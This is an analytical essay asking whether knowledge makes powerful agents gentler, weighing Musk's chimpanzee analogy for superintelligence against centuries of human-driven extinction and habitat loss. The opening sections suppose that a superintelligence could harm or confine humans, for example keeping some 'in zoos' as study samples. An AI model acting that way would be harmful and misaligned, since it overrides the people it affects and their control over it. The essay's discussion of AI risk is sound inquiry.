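# Does greater knowledge make powerful agents kinder to weaker species?

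## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

The idea that knowledge improves conduct is old. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, held that nobody does wrong knowingly. One form of the idea is that an agent with great power over weaker beings will treat them better as it comes to understand more. This has entered the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some people expect a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, to be gentle for that reason. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence treats people, but the claim can be tested against the record of how humans have treated other species over several centuries of learning about them and gaining power over them.

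### Musk's chimpanzees

Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind the AI company xAI, has argued from one part of that record, the human treatment of chimpanzees. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned a "maximum truth-seeking AI", arguing that an AI built to understand people would be less likely to wipe them out. Fox aired this part of the interview on 17 April, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Musk said people could decide to hunt down every chimpanzee, but "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats", as quoted by the lifestyle site Man of Many.

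The fullest record of the argument is a transcript from the Dwarkesh Podcast of 5 February 2026. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Elon Musk answered that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them, though they could. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for from AI. Musk thought an AI with the right values would do better and would care about expanding human civilisation.

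Musk returned to the comparison in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August 2026 and broadcast on 20 October. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he suggested that a superintelligence might have little interest in controlling people, much as people do not usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in a forest. In a longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the chimpanzees are in a nature reserve and humans watch from a distance.

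Years earlier, Musk had used the same animals as a warning. He told the television programme Axios on HBO in November 2018 that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it "pushed all the other ones ...". According to the report of the interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also said that the few remaining gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees live in zoos or in jungles so confined that they amount to big cages, and that humans could end up the same way.

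Musk's hope and his warning can be reconciled. In 2018 he was talking only about an advantage in intelligence, but since 2023 he has been talking about an intelligence motivated by curiosity. Even then, he said on the podcast that the good outcome was a matter of probabilities, not certainties. His position is therefore narrower than the objection in Yampolskiy's catalogue, which holds that intelligence brings benevolence by itself. But his example of an inquisitive species sparing a weaker one is humans and chimpanzees, so the human record is relevant to his version too.

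### Why knowledge might lead to kindness

Musk's own reason is curiosity. In a talk on Twitter in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than people. By 2026 he had added that wiping out humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, while an observer would permanently lose everything it could learn from watching humans develop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replied that being more interesting than rocks does not make humans more interesting than every alternative.

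The calculation fits some human behaviour well. Biologists argue for protecting obscure species because extinction destroys information. But people can also satisfy their curiosity about an animal by harming it. As the great auk, a large flightless seabird, became rarer, collectors wanted it more. In 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair on the Icelandic island of Eldey to supply a dealer in specimens.

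Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, argues from moral insight instead. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he says that evolution gave people some concern for their kin and for partners who return favours, and that reasoning then extends this concern further than evolution did. Someone who defends their conduct to the rest of a group has to offer reasons the others could accept, and "it benefits me" is not one. A person who agrees that their own interests count for no more than a neighbour's similar interests will find it hard to say why the principle should stop at the edge of the tribe or the nation. Singer thinks it should not stop at the edge of the species either, since any animal with sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure, has interests too. He and others use the word speciesism for giving those interests less weight because of the animal's species. He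 compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may not know where they will get off. He claims that reasoning pushes people steadily towards wider concern, against self-interest and loyalty to the group, but not that everyone gets all the way there.

The psychologist Steven Pinker turned the escalator into a hypothesis about history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). IQ scores rose through the twentieth century, most steeply on questions that require abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that the same habit of abstraction helped people step outside their own point of view and so make better moral judgements. He calls this a moral Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who drew attention to the rising scores. Growing concern for animals is an especially clear case for him because animals could not campaign for themselves, so people's concern had to come from moral principle.

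Pinker, though, argues that reason favours nonviolence under certain conditions: agents must care about their own welfare and live among others who can help them, hurt them and argue back. The mechanism should therefore be strongest between people of roughly equal standing and weakest where the gap in power is widest, as it is between humans and animals such as hens, which cannot argue back, or between a superintelligence and humans. Skill at finding the truth in one field also does not obviously spread to others. Patel reminded Musk that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that a scientist who cannot escape a system will do physics within it. His reply concedes much of the point, since it implies that the system, rather than the physicist's grasp of the truth, determines what the physics is for.

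People can leave other species alone out of prudence, without any moral progress. They eat crops that insects pollinate and fish that depend on other fish, and the more of these links ecologists trace, the more reasons even a selfish person has to leave other species alone. In *Extinction* (1981), Paul and Anne Ehrlich imagined an airline passenger who sees a workman prising rivets out of the wing. The plane can probably fly without any one of them, but nobody knows which missing rivet will bring it down, and the Ehrlichs thought a society that lets species disappear is taking the same kind of gamble.

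Dependence on a weaker species may be the most reliable of these motives, but only while it lasts. It is not benevolence, which means caring about others for their own sake. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 as cars and tractors took over their work, even though people had not come to dislike horses.

### Kindness to what?

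People who argue about the human record often conflate what humans know about a species, how much they care about it, what rules they make for it and what happens to it. Chimpanzees show how these can differ. Jane Goodall began watching them in 1960 at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, and within months saw them making tools. Her films and books made many people fond of them. In the 1970s governments agreed to ban international commercial trade in wild chimpanzees. Yet the species is endangered and its numbers are still falling.

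Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. A biologist can know an insect thoroughly and feel nothing for it, voters can love an animal and elect a government that does nothing to protect it, and officials can pass a law that nobody enforces. Much of the apparent conflict between Musk's statements arises because they describe different steps. "We aspire to protect their habitats" describes caring, the protected zones are a rule, and the very small habitat is what the animals actually get. Anyone in the chimpanzees' position would presumably want to know about that outcome first.

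Saving a species is also different from treating its members well. In 1990 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed wild chimpanzees as endangered but left captive ones in the milder category of threatened, with a special rule that let laboratories and animal trainers keep using them. Until it dropped the distinction in 2015, the agency worked to preserve the species while permitting experiments on its members. The two aims sometimes conflict. New Zealand plans to eradicate rats, stoats and possums by 2050, which means killing a great many sentient animals so that native birds can survive. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, so the species is in almost no danger of extinction, but its numbers don't show how well individual hens live.

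Which of these we should expect to improve depends on the agent's motive. Singer's argument concerns individuals, because in his view only individuals have experiences and a species as such has no interests to weigh. A prudent agent would protect a function, such as pollination, and any insect that performs it would do. A curious agent needs only a population large enough to study. In 虎嗅网's account, Musk hopes that an AI with a thirst for knowledge will regard human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. But people rarely keep every valuable sample, and they don't usually consider how a living sample would prefer to live. An AI that valued humans in the same way could keep some of them in zoos like those in Musk's 2018 warning.

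### Why the trend alone cannot settle it

Plotting human knowledge against the number of animals killed or species lost would not settle the question, because knowledge helps people both protect and harm other species. When a marine biologist discovers where a fish gathers to spawn, regulators learn which waters to close, but fishing fleets also learn where to fish. In general, the science that gives people reasons to spare other species comes from the same institutions as chainsaws, sonar and fertiliser.

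A simple formula keeps the two effects apart. Let power stand for all the harm an agent could profitably do to others. It grows with the agent's capability, meaning how much the agent can bring about through knowledge, technology, numbers and organisation. Let restraint stand for the share of that harm which the agent chooses not to do. Then:

**harm = power × (1 − restraint)**

Suppose an agent with a power of 1 and no restraint does 1 unit of harm. Its power then grows tenfold and, as it learns about its victims, it begins to forgo half the harm it could profitably do. It now does 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 units of harm. The agent is much more considerate by any ordinary standard, but its victims suffer five times as much as before. To keep harm at its original level, the agent would have to forgo 90% of the harm it could profitably do, since 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.

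| Growth in power | Harm if restraint rises from 0 to 50% | Restraint needed to keep harm level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 times the old level | 50% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 50 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 500 times | 99.9% |

If an agent starts with no restraint and multiplies its power by *k*, it must forgo a share of 1 − 1/*k* of the possible harm to keep total harm from rising. An agent that already forgoes half the possible harm must forgo 95% after a tenfold rise in power. For total harm to fall, the share of possible harm the agent still allows itself must shrink faster than its power grows. Small lapses also do more harm at the top of the scale. With a power of 100, a slip from 99% restraint to 98% doubles the harm.

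The formula is only an accounting device. Nobody has measured human power over nature on a single scale, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration. But the formula does show that "knowledge makes agents kinder" can mean either that restraint rises with knowledge or that restraint rises enough for harm to fall. Singer's and Pinker's arguments are mainly about restraint. Anyone who hopes to be safe from a superintelligence also needs harm to stay low, and restraint could rise for centuries without that happening.

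Because the definition of power includes the word "profitably", an agent's power also falls when harming others becomes less profitable. Diabetics once relied on insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. In the early 1980s manufacturers began to sell human insulin made in bacteria, and the trade in animal insulin shrank. Knowledge reduced a use of animals, but hardly anyone had to give anything up, so in the formula power fell and restraint stayed the same. Such changes are welcome and may prove more common than sacrifice, but they are poor evidence of how an agent behaves when it still profits from harming others.

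### What would count as evidence

A fall in harm supports the claim best when the harm was still possible and profitable but the agent gave it up anyway. The knowledge also has to come before the restraint, and no better explanation should be available. Exhaustion is an obvious alternative explanation, because hunters who have emptied a forest kill fewer animals the next year whatever they think of them. Wealth is harder to rule out. Rich societies tend to have more scientists and can also more easily afford to leave a forest standing, so a comparison of countries may mistake the effect of wealth for the effect of knowledge of biology.

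Better tests hold power and incentives roughly constant and vary knowledge. Researchers can give information about animals to a random half of a group and then track what both halves buy or eat, which is much better evidence than what people say they feel. To judge a law, they can compare the outcome with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the law, since a species can decline under protection and still be better off than it would have been. Which animals benefit also matters, because if moral insight is the cause, protection should eventually reach creatures that are neither charming nor useful, roughly in proportion to their capacity to suffer.

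It would count against the claim if restraint came only after the prey had gone or a cheaper substitute had appeared. It would also count against it if well-informed people behaved like everyone else as soon as kindness required a sacrifice, or if those who knew most about an animal used the knowledge mainly to get more out of it. A rise in total harm is weaker evidence, because growing power can increase harm even while restraint is growing. Such a rise would refute only the stronger claim that learning more leaves the weak better off.

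## Have extinctions slowed as human knowledge grew?

Extinction is the easiest harm to count because it is final and because bones and shells preserve evidence of it from periods without written records. Two papers from 2025 found that recorded extinctions peaked about a century ago and have declined since. Ecology, genetics and the study of animal behaviour grew enormously over the same decades. If this growth in knowledge caused the decline, it would be good evidence that understanding makes powerful agents gentler. But the decline has several other possible causes, and some biologists think extinctions are still speeding up.

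### Losses before science

People had helped to destroy many species before writing was invented. By the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, nearly two-thirds of the genera of large vertebrates had died out, according to Hatfield, Allen and colleagues in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* A genus is a group of closely related species, such as horses, donkeys and zebras. The extinct animals included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a relative of the wombat as heavy as a rhinoceros.

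Scientists have argued for decades over whether hunters or a changing climate killed these animals. The extinctions followed people's arrival on new continents, which points to hunters. But archaeologists have found few sites where people butchered the species that vanished, and some of the arrivals coincided with large swings in climate.

Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, tested both explanations on the 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. For each species they took the date of the youngest fossil or the last sighting. The youngest known fossil is nearly always older than the last living animal, so they estimated the gap from how often the species appears in the fossil record. They then used a statistical model to identify when the extinction rate changed, and found four increases: between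 about 64,000 and 32,000 years ago, between 16,000 and 9,500, between 2,300 and 600, and between about 180 and 120 years ago. The first two overlap with the arrival of people in Australia and the Americas.

The team also tried to reproduce the fall in the number of mammal species from one variable at a time.

| Variable | Accuracy in predicting mammal losses |
|---|---|
| Area of land that humans occupied | 97.1% |
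| Human population density | 96.0% |
| Global temperature | 63.6% |
| Speed of temperature change | 60.2% |
| None (a constant extinction rate) | 59.4% |

Neither climate variable predicted extinctions significantly better than assuming a constant extinction rate. The geography also fits the human explanation. Australia's extinction rate rose when people arrived, though there was no major climate shift there at the time. Africa and Eurasia lost far fewer species, perhaps because their mammals had evolved alongside human ancestors and were used to them as predators.

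The test has weaknesses. A single global temperature curve cannot capture a regional drought. Human numbers also rose as the losses accumulated, so almost any steadily rising quantity would probably have fitted the losses fairly well. Hatfield and colleagues still consider the relative roles of hunting and climate unsettled, especially for individual species, though few researchers doubt that people contributed.

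On islands the human role is much clearer. People spread across the Pacific during the past 3,500 years and probably wiped out about 1,000 bird species. Many island birds could not fly and had never met a ground predator, and the settlers brought rats that ate eggs and chicks. Hatfield and colleagues cite recent estimates that about 12% of all bird species have died out over the past 130,000 years, most of them on islands. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (Matthews, Sayol and colleagues, 2026) reports that extinctions typically began as soon as people settled an island. The Hawaiian Islands have lost about 70% of their native land birds, and Rodrigues, in the Indian Ocean, has lost every reptile species that lived only there. More than 750 other island bird species probably died out without leaving any trace that scientists have found.

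None of this directly tests the claim about knowledge. Ice-age hunters surely knew the habits of their prey, but they could not know how many animals were left across a continent. Even light hunting can reduce a slow-breeding species such as the mammoth, too gradually for any one generation to notice. The prehistoric losses still show how much harm people could do with stone tools, fire and canoes, probably without meaning to wipe out any species.

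### How to measure a rate of extinction

Species also die out without human help, so researchers compare recent losses with the background extinction rate, the rate at which species died out before human influence. The usual unit is extinctions per million species per year. There are fewer than a million mammal species, but following 1,000 species for 1,000 years also gives a million "species-years".

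Andermann and colleagues' counts allow a worked example. About 5,700 mammal species are alive today and 80 have died out since 1500, so roughly 5,780 existed in 1500. Over the 520 years to 2020:

**80 ÷ (5,780 × 520) × 1,000,000 ≈ 27 extinctions per million species per year**

How far the recent extinction rate exceeds the background rate depends on which background estimate is used, and the estimates vary widely. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a range of 0.1 to 1 for fossil marine invertebrates and up to 1.8 for some groups of large animals. At 1.8, about five mammal species would have died out since 1500 anyway, and the actual number, 80, is about 15 times that. An earlier study of North American mammals over the past 66 million years put their rate at about 0.25, which would make the recent rate more than 100 times the background. Andermann and colleagues estimate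 a rate of only 0.04 for mammals 126,000 years ago, which would make the recent rate nearly 700 times the background.

Unequal time spans also make recent extinction rates look worse than they should beside fossil rates. Extinctions tend to come in bursts. A rock layer covering a million years averages these bursts with the long quiet periods between them, while a five-century window may fall entirely within one. On the other hand, nearly 30% of land vertebrate species live in places where fossils seldom form, so a future palaeontologist would miss most of the present losses. Hatfield and colleagues discuss both distortions and recommend caution with any single figure for how many times higher recent rates are than fossil ones.

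Almost everyone agrees that the recent extinction rate is well above the background rate. But comparing one century or decade with the next is more useful for finding out whether people have become gentler.

### Faster or slower since 1900?

Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023), in *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, found that extinctions have accelerated. They examined about 5,400 genera of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians and counted 73 that had died out since 1500. About two would have died out at the background rate, so the recent rate is about 35 times higher. Of the 73 genera, 18 disappeared between 1500 and 1800 and 55 after that, a rise from 6 per century to about 25. Ceballos and Ehrlich also projected that if some 370 endangered genera, most of them with only one species, all died out by 2100, the rate since 1800 would be 354 times the background.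 Much of the steep rise in their paper comes from this projection, which assumes that conservation fails in every case.

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, repeated the exercise with plants, fungi and all kinds of animals. They used the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of species by extinction risk. The version they downloaded covered 163,022 species in 22,760 genera. They counted a genus as extinct if every described species in it was extinct, and dated its extinction to the last record of its last surviving species.

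By this method, 102 genera have gone extinct since 1500, 90 of animals and 12 of plants. Birds and mammals account for 58 of them, but each group has lost less than 2% of its genera. Islands hold only about a fifth of plant and animal species, yet 76% of the extinct genera lived only on islands. Most of the others lived in fresh water.

Wiens and Saban also found that extinctions rose when counted by century, with the highest total in the twentieth. When they counted by decade, the three worst were the 1870s, the 1890s and 1900–1909, and the rate fell after that. Because the twentieth century began near the peak, a single total for the whole century hides the later fall. The two teams therefore disagree less about the data than about how long a period to count over.

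The decline remained when Wiens and Saban excluded the 2010s, the decade with the least complete records. It also remained when they added 37 genera that the Red List describes as possibly extinct, although, taken alone, those genera disappeared fastest in the 1960s. But with about a hundred genera lost over five centuries, most decades had only a few losses, so reclassifying a few genera could noticeably change the curve.

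In October 2025 the same two biologists published a larger study, *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, with Saban as first author. It covered 912 plant and animal species that have died out in the past 500 years. Extinctions of plants, arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago and have declined since, according to *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), an account from Wiens's university. The environmental news site Mongabay reports that nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, almost a quarter of those in Hawaii. On the continents, three-quarters of the losses were in rivers and lakes.

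Andermann and colleagues' results for mammals don't fit either account perfectly. Their model detected no change in the extinction rate after an increase somewhere between about 1838 and 1903, so the rate may have stayed high.

Ceballos and Ehrlich were not persuaded by the first of the 2025 papers. Ceballos called the disagreement largely semantic, according to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, and both men argued that collapsing populations matter more than whether the last individual is still alive. Ehrlich said that counting species means nothing if only a small population of each insect species is left. Their argument doesn't disprove the decline in recorded extinctions, but it is a fair objection to treating that decline as good news, because a species reduced from ten million animals to a few hundred still isn't counted as extinct.

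### The species nobody counted

Specialists have assessed only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species for the Red List, and they know birds and mammals far better than snails or beetles. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, tried to correct for this by extrapolating from land snails, whose empty shells remain after the animals die. They estimated that 150,000 to 260,000 of the roughly 2 million known species have died out since 1500, whereas the Red List records fewer than 1,000.

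Snails may be a poor guide to other species because many live on a single island or hillside, and *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* notes that the top of the range may be too high. But *Extinction accounts*, a paper on Polynesian tree snails, reports that studies of shell collections suggest at least twice as many mollusc species have probably died out as the Red List records. *This is the way the world ends* estimates that 9,111 species of Australian land and freshwater invertebrates have gone extinct since European colonisation, while the official lists recognise 10. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1,465 to 56,828, but even the lowest figure is more than 100 times the official count.

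Wiens and Saban reply that the sample of insects on the Red List probably exaggerates the losses. They found 32 insect genera that still have living species but whose only assessed species is extinct, which suggests that assessors look first at insects they already suspect are extinct. They calculate that even if the sample were unbiased, it would imply only about 139 more extinct genera among the nearly 87,000 insect genera that nobody has assessed.

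Researchers also disagree about which species to include in the denominator when calculating the share that have gone extinct. In February 2025 Wiens and Saban published an opinion article questioning whether a sixth mass extinction is under way. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine objected that the article made extinction look rare by dividing known losses by all known species, including the many that nobody has checked. Cowie gives the example of molluscs. About 300 of the roughly 6,000 evaluated species are extinct, or 5%, but nobody has assessed tens of thousands of others. In *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*, Wiens and Saban (2025) treated their critics' position as a concession. In their paper on genera, published the following month, they divide by assessed genera only.

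Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a "mass extinction". Palaeontologists usually recognise five, and a common threshold is the loss of 75% of species in less than two million years. Cowie told AFP (2023) that a sixth has not yet happened by that definition, which he considers arbitrary, but that it will if species keep dying out at the current rate. Hatfield and colleagues judge that the losses so far are far smaller than those after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, but probably larger than those in most extinction events since. *Forty years later*, a review of the five great extinctions, ranks the present pace as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years, but notes that the total number of species lost is still very small.

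Cowie and his co-authors also worry about the political effect of playing down a mass extinction, which they wrote "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen" (quoted in The Spectator Australia). Wiens thinks exaggerating extinction harms conservation more than playing it down does. But he also told Science News that climate change could wipe out 30 or 40% of all species within a century.

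The uncounted species have no extinction dates, so they could raise the total a hundredfold without showing whether losses sped up or slowed down after 1900. The Australian team predicts that between 39 and 148 invertebrate species would die out in 2024. Their central estimate for the whole colonial period averages about 39 a year, so they see no slowdown among invertebrates, which make up most of the country's wildlife. However, both numbers come from a model rather than from dated losses.

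### Why the Red List keeps growing

The Red List is also the source of the most quoted figures on species at risk. The update of 9 July 2026 covers 175,909 species, of which 49,505 are threatened, meaning vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered, according to *2026* (2026), an account by Artensterben, a website that tracks extinct species. In 2018 the threatened total was 26,197, according to Discover Wildlife. The number of species listed as threatened has therefore almost doubled in eight years, though the number actually in danger may not have.

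| Red List update | Species assessed | Threatened | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93,577 | 26,197 | 28.0% |
| October 2025 | 172,620 | 48,646 | 28.2% |
| July 2026 | 175,909 | 49,505 | 28.1% |

But the number of assessed species grew at almost the same pace. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) gives the same share for October 2025. Much of the increase therefore comes from biologists examining species for the first time. Craig Hilton-Taylor, the head of the Red List unit, told the BBC that species in some overlooked groups are "jumping on to the list in a threatened category" (BBC's *Red List*). The July 2026 update includes 201 mollusc species that live only at hot vents on the deep-sea floor, and 125 of them are threatened, mainly by plans for seabed mining. Scientists discovered many of these animals only in the past ten years.

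A constant share of threatened species does not mean that nature is stable, either, because assessors do not choose species at random and the mix of birds, fungi, snails and fish changes with each update. Reassessing the same species gives better evidence, and the results are mixed. In 2026 the desert rain frog of southern Africa moved into the threatened group as diamond mines and energy projects spread through its range, while the numbat, an Australian marsupial, moved out of the group.

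### Did knowledge cause the slowdown?

The decline in recorded extinctions after about 1910, if it is real, coincided with the growth of biology. Wiens and Saban mention three other things that could have contributed to the decline: the most vulnerable species had already gone, recent extinctions are missing from the list, and conservation worked. Only the third would support the idea that knowledge made people kinder.

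Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300 and killed moa, its giant flightless birds, until none were left a couple of centuries later. Something similar may have happened across the world's islands by 1900, when ships had already carried rats, cats, pigs and goats to most of them. Species that could not live with these animals died out, leaving hardier ones. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that 3.12% of land vertebrates found only on islands have died out since 1500, compared with 0.30% of other land vertebrates. If vulnerable species were running out, people became less able to do further harm without becoming any more restrained.

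Exhaustion cannot be the whole explanation, because many vulnerable island species remain. About 34% of the vertebrates found only on islands are still threatened. Island wildlife could also still collapse suddenly long after 1900. In the 1970s, officials in French Polynesia released a predatory snail to control another snail that was damaging crops. The predator ate the native tree snails instead, and *Extinction accounts* reports that 52% of the species in their family died out within ten years. The officials were trying to help farmers by applying the ecological knowledge that predators can control pests.

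Late declarations also make recent extinctions look rarer than they were. The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that wintered around the Mediterranean, was last recorded in 1995, but the IUCN declared it extinct only in October 2025, according to Artensterben's *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025). Wiens and Saban date an extinction by the last record of the species rather than by the declaration, so a delay doesn't put it in the wrong decade. But counts for recent decades start too low and rise gradually as later updates add species.

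The July 2026 update shows this happening. It added 15 animals to the extinct category, and biologists had last recorded at least eight of them in 1946 or later, well after the supposed peak. Among them are two mulgaras, small carnivorous marsupials last recorded in 1962 and 1965. Taxonomists did not recognise either as a separate species until 2023, so nobody could have noticed before then that a species was gone. Corrections occasionally go the other way, as when a Californian fly listed as extinct was found alive in 2023. Wiens and Saban doubt that delay explains the whole decline, because the decline began more than 100 years ago and most of the missing records should have arrived by now. That seems right for birds and mammals but is much less certain for invertebrates, and researchers at the University of Vienna (2026) and their colleagues argue that undocumented extinctions are the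 norm.

Conservation has saved some species. By the end of the 1970s, foxes and feral cats had reduced the numbat to about 300 animals. Biologists worked out what was killing it, and conservationists poisoned the predators, fenced reserves and bred numbats in a zoo. There are now 2,000 to 3,000, though the species still occupies only 0.04% of its former range. This is the best kind of case for the claim, because knowledge came first and people spent money on an animal that earns them very little. But the numbat reached its low point some seven decades after the global peak in extinctions. Efforts like this one may have kept the extinction rate down since about the 1970s, but they cannot explain why it started to fall before the First World War.

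The changing causes of extinction are more revealing than the total. Mongabay reports that in Saban and Wiens's data, extinctions due to overhunting and invasive species have declined over time, while those due to habitat loss have increased. If a general growth in kindness had caused the slowdown, extinctions should also have declined where sparing other species means giving up the most money. Clearing land for farms, mines and cities is far more profitable than leaving rats on a remote island, yet losses from habitat destruction have grown. Most threatened species today live on the mainland, and habitat destruction is their main danger.

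Animal species can also survive for decades after losing most of their habitat, so the count of extinctions lags behind the damage. Biologists call the surviving species that are likely to disappear for this reason an extinction debt. Andermann and colleagues tried to estimate this debt for mammals. If the current rate of extinction continued, about 30 more species would die out by 2100. When the team instead used each species' present threat status and assumed that recent trends would continue, the estimate rose to 558.

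## How much habitat and wildlife is left?

Extinctions can lag decades behind habitat loss, so the amount of habitat and wildlife left is a more sensitive measure of how people treat other species than the number of extinctions.

### Land for crops and pasture

In 1700, crops covered about 2% of the world's ice-free land and pasture about another 2%. By 2000, crops covered 11% and pasture 24%. These estimates come from Klein Goldewijk and colleagues (2011), who reconstruct past land use from old statistics, maps and population figures. The early numbers are rough because few countries had surveyed their fields by 1700. The human population grew about tenfold over nearly the same period, from 600 million to more than 6 billion, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, a review of farming and conservation. Farmland, including pasture, grew almost ninefold, so the area per person stayed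 about the same.

People have also changed much of the land they do not farm. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, estimates that they have altered 70% of the land where plants can grow. The total weight of plants on land has fallen by about half since farming began.

The spread of farmland has since nearly stopped. The world's population has more than doubled since 1961, but farmland has grown by less than a tenth and has been roughly flat since about 2000. Better seeds and more fertiliser tripled the average cereal harvest per hectare, so farmers could feed more people from the same fields. This knowledge greatly benefited wild species, but, as with the switch to bacterial insulin, hardly anyone had to give anything up.

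Agricultural science can also open new land to farming. In the 1970s agronomists at Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research agency, worked out how to treat the acid soils of the Cerrado with lime, and they bred soybeans that would grow in the tropics. The Cerrado is a savanna nearly three times the size of Texas, and farms and ranches now occupy about half of it.

### Is deforestation slowing?

The world total can stay flat despite heavy clearing in the tropics, because farmers elsewhere are abandoning fields. The main source on forests is the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles governments' own statistics every five years. Its latest assessment (FAO 2025) found that deforestation, the conversion of forest to another use, had slowed from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million in the decade to 2025. *UN report* (Dwyer 2025), a summary for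 the climate news site Carbon Brief, gives the figure for the years between. The rest of the table comes from adding or subtracting these figures.

| Million hectares a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2015 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 17.6 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| New forest | 6.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Net loss | 10.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Deforestation has kept falling, but net forest loss stopped falling some time after 2000 because less new forest is appearing. Our World in Data's *Track how forests are changing around the world*, which uses the same statistics for shorter periods, puts the net loss for 2020–2025 at around 5 million hectares a year.

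Net figures also understate the loss of old forest, because a new eucalyptus plantation cancels out an old forest of the same size. The area of naturally regenerating forest shrank by 324 million hectares between 1990 and 2025, or about 9 million a year. A separate team using satellite images found a similar rate, with a net loss of 177 million hectares of natural forest between 2001 and 2020, according to Cockerill (2026) in *Scientists Calculated How Much Forest The World Lost This Century*. In the temperate zone alone, people turned 51 million hectares of natural forest into plantations, mostly in southern China, the eastern United States and southeastern Brazil. Plantations generally support far fewer wild species than natural forests do.

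Tropical primary forest, meaning old forest that people have not recently cleared, matters most for wildlife because so many species live there. The world lost 4.3 million hectares of it in 2025, an area about the size of Denmark, according to the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026). That was 36% less than in 2024, a year of record fires, but 46% more than a decade earlier. Because yearly totals vary with fires, losses from other causes are a better guide to what people are choosing to do. Losses from other causes fell by 23% to their lowest level in a decade, according to Mongabay's *Tropical forest loss falls in 2025* (2026).

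Tree cover loss, a widely quoted satellite measure, includes burnt forest that may grow back and plantations that foresters cut and replant. The FAO counts neither as deforestation, so a rise in tree cover loss need not contradict its good news. The World Resources Institute's *Indicators of Forest Extent* shows annual loss rising from 13.4 million hectares in 2001 to 25.5 million in 2025, when fires caused 42% of the total. When the institute and Google DeepMind sorted the losses since 2001 by cause, they judged only 34% to be permanent, though the share was 61% in tropical rainforests. The institute's *One-third of lost forests won't regrow, study finds* attributes 95% of the permanent loss to farming.

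### What happened in Brazil

The slowdown is uneven. Deforestation has roughly halved since the 1990s in South America and Asia. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, forest loss from causes other than fire reached a record in 2025, as people cleared land for small farms and cut wood for charcoal. Bolivia lost more primary forest that year than any country except Brazil.

Brazil's record is the most informative, because clearing there has risen and fallen while the forest remained large and beef and soy remained profitable. Landowners and settlers cleared about 27,800 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon in 2004 and about 4,600 in 2012. The annual figure rose to about 13,000 by 2021, then fell to 3,335 in the year to July 2026, the lowest since records began in 1988, according to AsiaOne's *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). Clearing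 in the Cerrado fell by 23.8% in a year and also reached a record low, according to *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica*, an announcement by Brazil's space agency, INPE.

Neither exhaustion nor a cheaper substitute can explain a fall of 88% from the 2004 level, so this counts as restraint. Knowledge helped too, since officials use satellite images to find illegal clearings in time to act. But Brazilians knew no less about rainforests in 2021 than in 2012. The government's willingness to enforce the law had changed, and the World Resources Institute links the latest fall to stronger enforcement and heavier penalties under President Lula. A rancher who leaves trees standing for fear of a fine shows restraint but is not necessarily kinder.

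### Forests that return, and forests lost elsewhere

Between 2015 and 2025, China gained about 1.7 million hectares of forest a year and Russia about 0.9 million, and Australia went from losing forest to gaining it. The United States went from gaining 437,000 hectares a year in 2000–2015 to losing 120,000 a year.

Forest often returns to a region because farming has moved elsewhere. By the middle of the nineteenth century, farmers had cleared more than half of southern New England. Railways then brought cheaper wheat from the Midwest, where it was grown on former prairie. New England families abandoned their stony hill farms, and trees grew over the fields.

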